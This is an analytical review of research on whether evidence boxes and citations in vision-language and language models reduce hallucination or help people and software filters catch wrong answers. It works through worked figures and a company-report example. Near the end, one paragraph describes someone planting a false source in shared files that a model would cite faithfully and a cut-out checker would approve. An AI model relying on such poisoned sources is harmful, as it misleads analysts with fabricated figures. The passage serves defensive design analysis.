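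The scoring also doesn't measure hallucination. Software breaks each answer into separate pieces of information and counts how many pieces of the reference answer appear in the model's answer. If the reference answer is "£41.2 million", a model that answers "£41.2 million, thanks to strong summer bookings" would get full marks even if the document never mentions bookings. Even the three-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore can't show that the model made fewer unsupported claims. De Grandis and colleagues write that their training reduces "hallucinated attributions", but they use that term for boxes in the wrong place.

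The missing control is a copy of each model trained on the same answers with the bounding boxes deleted. Training took 24 hours on two A100 GPUs, so this control would have needed only about two more GPU-days per model.

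## What do experiments on photographs and on text citations show?

Two studies outside document question answering used this kind of control and reached different conclusions. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) compares models trained on photographs with and without boxes. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained on the same text answers with and without citations.

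### Training on boxes around objects

Object hallucination occurs when a model describing a photograph mentions something that isn't there, such as a fork beside a plate. Several teams had reported that training a model to locate objects reduces such errors. Geigle and colleagues doubted this because the evidence came mainly from yes/no questions about MSCOCO, a collection of photographs that most vision-language models have trained on.

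They built vision-language models from three language models (Llama-3 8B, Phi-3-mini and Vicuna 1.5 7B) and one image encoder, with a second version of Vicuna that used a different connector to the encoder. The basic training had 593,000 examples of captions and yes/no questions. The researchers then trained further copies with one or both of these tasks added:

- Referring expressions (640,000 examples): the model reads a description of an object and writes its box, or reads a box and describes what is inside.
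- Grounded captioning (150,000 examples): the model writes a caption that includes the coordinates of each object it mentions.

The copies with extra tasks were trained on up to 2.3 times as many examples, so an improvement might have come from the additional training alone. That should favour grounding, so a finding that grounding doesn't help would be more convincing.

The training did teach the models to locate objects. After training on both tasks, the three models with the standard connector drew an adequate box (IoU of at least 0.5) for 72–74% of the descriptions in one test, and the other version of Vicuna did so for 42%.

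### Counting invented objects

Geigle and colleagues used three measures of hallucination. One of them, POPE, counts a model's correct answers to yes/no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Its questions about absent objects name a random object, a common one, or, in the hardest kind, one that often appears alongside the things in the picture.

CHAIR measures hallucination in captions the model writes freely:

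CHAIR = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

If a caption mentions a plate, a cup and a fork, but the photograph shows no fork, the score is 1/3, or 33%. A caption that mentions only the plate scores a perfect 0%, so the researchers also measured coverage, the share of the photograph's labelled objects that the caption mentions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that fewer invented objects are an improvement only if the model still mentions the real ones.

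For FaithScore, a language model splits the caption into single facts, including colours and counts, and another model checks each fact against the image. The score is the percentage of facts that pass.

### Better at locating, no better at describing

The table shows results for short captions of photographs from Objects365, a collection the models had not trained on. It compares the basic training with training that also included both grounding tasks.

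| Language model | Invented objects (CHAIR) | FaithScore | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 14.5% → 12.5% | 88.7 → 88.0 | 27.7% → 28.2% |
| Phi-3 | 13.0% → 12.3% | 88.3 → 88.9 | 29.2% → 28.8% |
| Vicuna | 12.4% → 12.6% | 88.8 → 90.2 | 27.4% → 26.3% |
| Vicuna, other connector | 15.8% → 16.7% | 86.2 → 86.5 | 25.8% → 25.9% |

On average, the share of invented objects fell by only 0.4 points. Llama-3 had the largest improvement by this measure, but its FaithScore got slightly worse. In captions of about 95 words, the average share was 28.9% without the grounding tasks and 28.8% with them.

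On MSCOCO photographs, models invented only 3–5% of the objects they mentioned, with or without grounding. Tests on familiar photographs may therefore understate how often models hallucinate, although Objects365 also has more object categories to get wrong.

On the yes/no questions, training on referring expressions alone raised accuracy on the hardest questions in all twelve comparisons (four models on three sets of questions), by 3.1 points on average. It lowered accuracy on the questions with random objects in all twelve, by 3.7 points on average. We would expect this if the models had simply become more likely to answer "no", because they would wrongly confirm fewer absent objects that seem plausible, and also deny more objects that are present. The published accuracy figures can't confirm this explanation, but they show how a test with only the hardest questions could make grounding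 look useful.

### Asking for boxes in the caption

Geigle and colleagues also asked the eight models trained on grounded captioning to include boxes in their captions. On Objects365, the share of invented objects fell by 0.01 to 2.37 points across all eight models, but coverage also fell by 2.0 to 3.7 points.

On average, 100 captions written without boxes mentioned about 186 objects, of which 25 were invented. With boxes, they mentioned 159, of which 20 were invented. Adding boxes therefore removed about 21 real objects and five invented ones. Dropping the same number of objects at random would have achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in invented objects. On MSCOCO, the share of invented objects rose for five of the eight models, and coverage fell for all of them.

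Some captions show how a model can draw a box and still make an error. One model described a nonexistent woman in a painting and drew a box for her. Another box correctly enclosed a rhinoceros, but the caption called it an elephant. The second case resembles a system that marks Norvane's 2024 table and then misreads the ferry row.

### Do these results apply to documents?

Geigle and colleagues trained each model for two to four days on a single graphics card, with less data than many comparable models used, and they say that grounding might help at a larger scale. They used only automatic measures. Their models date from 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones.

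Later work suggests why locating objects might not help. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) tested models on photographs from their own training data after masking some of the objects. The models hallucinated more on these than on altered photographs they had not seen. The study found that the models represented the images accurately and that the problem lay mainly in the last part of the model, which turns its internal representation into words. Teaching a model where objects are wouldn't fix a fault at that stage.

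Methods that don't use boxes can also reduce coverage when they reduce hallucination. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) reports that many existing remedies shorten responses and leave out real objects. Its method uses attention patterns instead of boxes to check each object as the model names it, and rewrites only the risky parts.

Results from photographs only partly apply to documents, because the likely errors differ. A model may add a fork to its description of a photograph because plates and forks often appear together, but no such association would lead it to report a ferry profit of £38.6 million. In a financial report, it is more likely to read the wrong row or the wrong year's table. Choosing the right row depends partly on locating it, so training on boxes could help more with documents than with photographs. The study could not have detected such a benefit, because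 its image encoder takes pictures 224 pixels wide, far too small to read a page of print. Its result agrees with VISA's comparison on documents but adds little evidence about misread numbers.

### GroundSight: a crop, a search and many refusals

Chen, Chen and Hong (2025), in *GroundSight*, tested a system that locates the evidence before answering. They used 1,938 questions about photographs taken with smart glasses, such as how many passengers the red car can seat. The answer isn't in the photograph, so the system has to identify the car and look up its seating capacity. An object detector draws a box around the car, software crops the photograph to the box, and a search of 900,000 images returns facts about the closest matches. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B then answers the question.

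The abstract reports that accuracy rose from 22.19% to 25.64% and that a separate method cut hallucination from 65.79% to 13.88%. Here, hallucination means any wrong answer. The two improvements come from different systems:

| System | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no search | 22.2% | 12.0% | 65.8% | 75% |
| Crop and search | 17.8% | 16.9% | 65.4% | 79% |
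| Crop, search and description | 25.6% | 3.8% | 70.6% | 73% |
| Model trained to decline, no search | 11.8% | 69.1% | 19.1% | 62% |
| Full system | 9.0% | 77.1% | 13.9% | 61% |

Cropping and searching lowered accuracy by more than four points. Accuracy rose only when the model also wrote a short description of the relevant object before answering. But that version gave more wrong answers than the model alone, because it rarely declined to answer.

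The box may have had little to do with the gain. Chen and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes repeated its own description and ignored the search results. They tested neither the description without the crop nor a search with the whole photograph, so the experiment can't show what the crop contributed.

To reduce hallucination, the model was fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to difficult types of question, such as who invented something. The full system also uses cropping, searching, describing and a filter for poor search results. It declined 77% of the questions and answered only 9% correctly.

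Refusals can explain almost all of the fall in hallucination. If the original model had refused questions at random until it answered as few as the full system, its hallucination rate would have fallen from 65.8% to about 17.1%, a drop equal to 94% of the reported improvement. The full system was somewhat better than random at choosing what to answer, but 61% of the answers it gave were still wrong. The paper's overall score gives up to one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a refusal. The full system scored −0.049, which is lower than the zero it would have scored by refusing every question.

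We can learn little from this about evidence boxes in documents, because *GroundSight* uses the crop as a search query, whereas a box around Norvane's 2024 table contains the answer itself. *SciEGQA* is a much closer test of locating evidence first, since its model had to answer from its own crops of scientific papers.

### What ALCE measured

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ALCE, states that citing sources "has the promise to improve correctness and alleviate hallucination". People often cite ALCE as evidence for the stronger claim that citations reduce hallucination.

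The ALCE benchmark has 3,000 questions from three datasets: ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists, and ELI5 has questions that need an explanation. In the standard setup, a model receives 100-word passages from a search and cites them after each sentence. Correctness depends mainly on how much of the reference answer appears in the response. Citation recall is the share of sentences that another model judges to be fully supported by the cited passages.

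Gao and colleagues didn't test the same model on the same passages without asking for citations, so the nearest comparison is with ChatGPT answering from memory, without passages. ChatGPT scored higher from memory than with five passages and citations on QAMPARI (32.9 against 20.8) and ELI5 (18.6 against 12.0), but lower on ASQA (38.3 against 40.4). Gao and colleagues think irrelevant passages distracted the model, so the lower scores with citations don't show that citing was harmful.

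Another of their experiments is closer to filtering. ChatGPT wrote four responses to each question, and software kept the one with the highest citation recall. On ASQA, citation recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8, but correctness stayed about the same (40.4 before and 40.2 after). On ELI5, citation recall rose from 51.1 to 69.3, and correctness fell slightly, from 12.0 to 11.4. The selected responses probably contained fewer unsupported sentences, which is a benefit, but they didn't include more of the right facts.

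### The same questions with and without citations

Unlike ALCE, *LongCite* compares models' answers with and without a request for citations. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models 1,000 questions and summarising tasks on long texts under both conditions. Models cited sources by writing the numbers of the supporting sentences after each statement. Software then removed the citations, and GPT-4o scored the answers for correctness out of 100.

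| Model | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| GLM-4 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 70.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| Mistral Large | 76.4 | 73.6 |

All seven models scored lower when they had to cite, by an average of 5.1 points. Zhang and colleagues think the format differed too much from what the models had seen in training. The citation prompt also numbered every sentence and included a worked example, so citing may not have caused the whole drop. When GLM-4 wrote its answer first and added citations in a separate step, the answer stayed the same.

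Training models on cited answers reversed the result. Zhang and colleagues used GLM-4 to write 44,600 questions and answers about long texts, then add citations to the answers. They trained two models on the cited answers and two more on the same answers with the citations removed. The models based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 71.7 when trained with citations and 67.6 without, and those based on GLM-4-9B averaged 70.4 and 65.6.

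This is the best evidence so far that learning to cite can improve answers. It contrasts with VISA, where the model trained on answers alone did slightly better on Wikipedia pages. But the models trained with citations also wrote citations during the test, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of citing while answering. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs. The version of GLM-4-9B trained with citations only matched the developer's chat model, which scored 70.8 without citations.

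Zhang and colleagues compared some responses by hand to see what had improved. They say the models trained with citations were better at finding evidence and hallucinated less, but give examples instead of a hallucination rate. They also noticed that the models trained without citations relied too much on the beginning of a text. Their explanation is that the sentence numbers in a half-written answer show the model which parts of the text it has already used.

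That explanation fits the scores. Training with citations added 8.6 and 13.2 points for the two models on summaries of government reports, but only 3.4 and 0.8 on questions about a single document. The analyst's question about ferry profits is much more like the single-document questions. Its answer is one number, so there is no partly written answer for a citation to guide.

### Newer experiments with citations

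How a model learns to cite may matter too. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite* (a different team from *SciEGQA*'s), argue that models treat a marker such as "[2]" as an empty placeholder, which leads them to misread citations or write markers for sources that don't exist. Their method gives each marker a representation based on the content of the document it stands for, and trains the model to pay attention to earlier markers as it writes. On ALCE's datasets, it beat the previous best method by 17.4% on correctness and 5.8% on citation quality. Both methods write citations, so the comparison doesn't show whether citing itself helps.

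Citations can also improve while the answers stay the same. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model propose up to ten sets of citations for each statement. For each set, software compared the statement's probability given only the cited sentences with its probability given the text without them, then chose the set with the largest drop. The average citation score rose from 73.8 to 77.5 without any change to the answers' wording.

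*VeriCite* (2025) uses another model to check citations. On ASQA, it gave more correct answers than other citation methods with all five models tested. On ELI5, its answers were less correct than those of the stronger methods, although its citations were much better. Checking sources may therefore help more with questions like the analyst's, which need short factual answers, than with questions that need explanations.

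*MMLongCite* (2025) tested vision-language models with long inputs. Two Qwen models had to cite at least one source per sentence, and the researchers varied the maximum from one to ten. Correctness stayed within 0.82 points of its level at the usual limit of three. The number of citations seems to matter little, but the study had no condition without citations.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found that statements citing relevant passages were more often factual than statements citing irrelevant ones. This correlation, like the similar one in *CiteVQA*, doesn't show that citing made the statements accurate.

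Asking for sources can also create errors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models on academic topics and found invented references only when the prompt asked for references. None of the 3,030 responses to other prompts contained a formal citation. Similarly, a document system can mark the wrong table only when it is asked to mark one.

### From sentence numbers to boxes

Experiments on text citations are closer to document question answering than experiments on photographs are, because the evidence is usually written and can be compared directly with the answer. But in *LongCite*, the model only has to copy a sentence number, whereas a vision-language model that writes an evidence box has to work out four coordinates, which most models do badly without special training. The positive result therefore applies best to systems that choose from numbered elements on a page,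 and perhaps to those that quote their evidence. It also comes from clean text, which the model did not have to read from an image. On a scanned page, a model may cite the right row but misread 41.2 as 47.2, an error that none of the text experiments could have measured.

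## Do evidence boxes help people and software catch wrong answers?

Drawing a box may help someone notice that an answer is wrong, even if it doesn't make the answer more accurate. The evidence on readers comes from studies of highlights on web pages, highlighted text, retrieved passages and links. None of these studies tested boxes on images of document pages. In some of them, people caught more errors when they could get to the source quickly, but in others they accepted more wrong answers because the source seemed to support them.

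### Highlights on web pages and in answers

The closest test used a browser extension (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026, *PageGuide*). In it, 92 students judged whether an AI agent's answers were right. Half the answers were wrong. The agent got some answers from one long web page, such as a timetable or a map, and others by working through several pages. Each student did eight tasks, four of them with highlights, boxes and clickable references that led to the evidence.

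In *HoT*, an earlier study from the same group (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models instead highlighted the key facts in a question and the places in their reasoning that used them. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same kind of answers without them.

| Study | Wrong answers caught: without → with highlights | Right answers accepted: without → with | Checking time: without → with |
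|---|---|---|---|
| *PageGuide* | 60% → 70% | 71% → 86% | Wrong answers 76 → 77 s, right answers 82 → 71 s |
| *HoT* | 72% → 55% | 79% → 84% | 62 → 47 s |

Highlights helped students accept right answers in both studies but had opposite effects on whether they caught wrong ones, possibly because the highlights marked different things. In *HoT*, they marked facts from the question, which can be correct even when the reasoning built on them is faulty, so a wrong answer could look well supported. In *PageGuide*, they took students to the place on the page where a mismatch would be visible. An evidence box could expose a wrong answer if it marks a table that contradicts it, or make the answer more convincing if the table seems to confirm it.

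*HoT* argues that highlights still help overall because models are usually right. By its figures, that holds only if more than about three quarters of the answers are right. If 90 out of 100 are right, students with highlights would reject 14 right answers instead of 19, but accept 4.5 wrong answers instead of 2.8. For an analyst preparing accounts, a false figure that goes unnoticed probably does more harm than a few unnecessary checks.

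The *PageGuide* results are more encouraging, but the students still made many mistakes. On the single-page tasks, which are most like document question answering, they judged 53% of answers correctly without highlights and 62% with them, when guessing would give 50%. With highlights, they also searched less by hand, scrolling 4.6 times per task instead of 6.0 and selecting text 1.2 times instead of 4.2, but this saved only about two seconds.

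Nguyen and colleagues also report that average checking time across all tasks fell from 73 to 67 seconds. Each of these averages is lower than the corresponding averages for both right and wrong answers, which shouldn't be possible if they come from the same data, so the size of the time saving is uncertain.

### A few paragraphs or the whole document

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that pointing to part of a document saves effort. The researchers asked 162 people in the United States to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group received the full PDF, another received three paragraphs that a keyword search had picked using the AI's answer, and a third received a language model's explanation of the answer.

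| Supporting material | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PDF | 45.8 s | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is an estimate from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the details were wrong. The paragraphs cut checking time by 28%, and readers caught at least as many errors as with the full document. They also rejected more right answers (about 16%, compared with 9%), perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain everything they needed. For answers that were lists or summaries, people with the full PDF were somewhat more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

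An evidence box should save time in a similar way while leaving the rest of the page in view. But Irons and colleagues discarded results from people who had barely opened the supporting material, so their figures describe readers who look at the source. A product also has to serve people who don't. Some of the wrong answers were also far from the truth, such as giving Canada as the location of a study done in Scotland. A figure from the wrong year's table would be harder to spot.

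People given explanations reported no more trust in the supporting material than the other groups did, but they trusted the AI behind the answers more and missed over half of its errors. Adding a verdict to a box, such as "supported by this table", might have the same effect.

### When the source seems to agree

People may still accept wrong answers even when they read the evidence carefully. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and its cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted, and had to rate whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they could keep or change their own answer.

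Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The most worrying cases were the 48 in which the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. In these, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

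The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their minds. Every physician saw citations, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse with the AI's answer alone. Still, these trained readers had to assess each passage before deciding, and many gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to contradict it.

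Less attentive readers may trust an answer more just because it cites a source. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 American adults, who rated answers on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Reference links raised trust by about the same amount when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The links also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, so they encouraged some checking. However, the experiment measured trust and willingness to share, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

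Other studies found readers more discerning. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. One citation raised trust about as much as five did. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, although checking right answers could take longer. But some participants said an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources.

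People open sources when a task asks them to judge a claim and the evidence is one click away. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes a fact-checking experiment in which 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim and only three opened none. An analyst with hundreds of figures to process might be less thorough.

### Checking the region with software

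Software can also filter answers before anyone sees them. It crops the boxed regions from the page images and gives them to a second model with the question and the answer. If that model classifies the answer as unsupported by the crops, the system withholds the answer or sends it to a person.

Tight boxes make this check harder. If the system answers £38.6 million and marks only the ferry row of the 2023 table, the cut-out contains a matching figure but no year. A checker that looks only for the figure would release the answer. Requiring the year as well would prevent this, but the checker would also reject a tight box around the correct row, which has no year either. Boxes around whole tables would avoid this problem.

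The filter also withholds correct answers that come with bad boxes. Liu and colleagues measured attribution hallucination rates for Qwen3.5-27B of 82.1% with coordinates and 40.5% with quotes. At those rates, a strict filter would release about 18 of every 100 correct answers with coordinates and about 60 with quotes.

These rates cover only correct answers, so researchers have to measure separately how many errors the filter stops. The published scores imply that about 10 in 100 answers were wrong or only partly right with coordinates, and about 13 with quotes. The error rate among the released answers would then depend on how many of the wrong ones the checker let through:

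| Share of wrong answers released | Error rate with coordinates | Error rate with quotes |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10% | 13% |
| 10% | 6% | 3% |
| 30% | 16% | 7% |
| 50% | 24% | 12% |

A filter lowers the error rate only if it releases a smaller share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. With coordinates, a checker that released 30% of the wrong answers would leave the user with 19 answers out of 100, three of them wrong, which is a higher error rate than with no filter.

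Even the figures of 18 and 60 may be too high for a real product, which has no reference boxes for the evidence to match. When Liu and colleagues relied only on a judge's view of the cut-outs, Qwen3-VL-8B had adequate evidence for 50% of its correct answers with quotes, down from 59%. A filter would also withhold almost a quarter of Qwen3.5-27B's answers with no evidence to examine, because the model gave usable quotes in only 76.1% of its responses. Asking the model again might recover some of these answers.

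### How many errors a check can stop

The dermatology study provides counts of both right and wrong answers, with physicians as the checkers. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues classed an answer as supported if at least two of them found a supporting passage. The published rates work out as follows:

| | Right AI answers | Wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|
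| Supported | 143 | 11 |
| Not supported | 25 | 13 |

Withholding the unsupported answers would have stopped 13 of the 24 wrong answers, but also 25 of the 168 right ones. The error rate among the answers still given would have fallen from 12.5% to 7.1%. Withholding 38 answers at random would have stopped only about five wrong ones, so the evidence check clearly helped identify wrong answers.

A model looking at a cut-out from a page may do worse than three physicians reading text. The study also didn't compare this check with an ordinary confidence score, which might have stopped as many errors. The 11 wrong answers that remained all had citations that most raters found convincing. These are the errors a person is most likely to accept, so a filter followed by a human check may catch fewer errors than their separate success rates suggest.

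Liu and colleagues tested a signal that is easier to compute, the similarity between a quote and the region that software assigns to it. They sorted each model's citations by similarity into five equal groups. Roughly 10% of citations in the lowest group matched crucial evidence, compared with 16% to 47% in the highest group, depending on the model. For Qwen3.5-27B, keeping only the top fifth of citations raised the share that matched from 30.6% to 43.6%.

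Similarity is therefore useful for deciding which boxes to show, but it's a weak test of whether a box marks crucial evidence. Even after discarding four fifths of the citations, more than half of the rest didn't match crucial evidence, although some of those may have marked other useful passages. The analysis scored only the citations, so it didn't measure whether answers with low-similarity citations were wrong more often, as they would have to be for similarity to filter out hallucinated answers.

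### Boxes for people who correct extracted data

Companies that extract data from invoices often have staff check the results. *ViG-LLM* (Bhoi, 2026) describes an Amazon system that adds boxes to help with this checking. Software trained on labelled documents first divides the page into blocks. The system then draws numbered horizontal lines over the image, and a language model picks the lines above and below the value instead of writing coordinates. The system cuts out that strip and repeats the process with vertical lines.

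A second model checks whether each cut-out contains the value. If the value is missing, the model indicates where to look next. People can also correct the final box, and the system can use their corrections as examples for later documents with the same layout.

On synthetic invoices, Claude Sonnet 4 working alone drew an accurate box (an IoU of at least 0.75) for 33% of values. Adding the lines raised this to 94%, adding the checking model raised it to 98%, and human corrections raised it to 100%. But the invoices came from only 50 templates, and the software that divides the page had been trained on examples from the same collection. On real receipts, results without the checking model ranged from 67% to 92%, depending on the language model.

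With Amazon's Nova Pro, the system cost $4.16 per 1,000 pages and took three to five seconds per document. With Claude Opus, it cost $82.50 and took 16 to 20 seconds. These figures are for locating one value on each page, so an invoice with ten values could cost about ten times as much.

All these scores measure the boxes. Bhoi says the system made it easier for analysts in a finance operation to verify extracted data, but gives no figures for time saved or errors caught. The published procedure also doesn't use the checking model to filter out wrong values. It repeats the search until the model finds the value in the cut-out, and has no rule for a value that isn't on the page. A developer could limit the number of searches and send any value that isn't found to a person, since a failed search may mean that the language model invented the value.

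### When the source itself is wrong

Readers and filters compare an answer with the marked region, so both can approve an answer that repeats a mistake in the source. If Norvane's next annual report corrects the 2024 ferry profit to £36 million but the search returns only the older report, the checking model and the analyst will both find £41.2 million in the marked table.

A box can reveal outdated information that comes from the model's memory. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a recreation centre that often changes its opening hours. If an agent reports an old closing time, a highlight on the current timetable will expose the error. But if the timetable is also out of date, the highlight will support the wrong time.

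Someone with access to Norvane's shared files could also plant a false source, such as a page titled "Revised results by division" that gives a ferry profit of £52 million. If the search returned that page, the model could cite it accurately, and a checker that saw only the cut-out would have no basis for rejecting the answer. An analyst might notice that the page had no author or didn't match the company's usual layout, but only by looking outside the box.

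Showing where a region comes from would help with both problems. Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that physicians would judge only the text. A product that shows a cut-out without its document title and date also hides its source, though unintentionally. Software could also search for other versions of the same figure before releasing an answer. If it found the corrected report, it could show the analyst both tables with their dates, one giving £41.2 million and the other £36 million.
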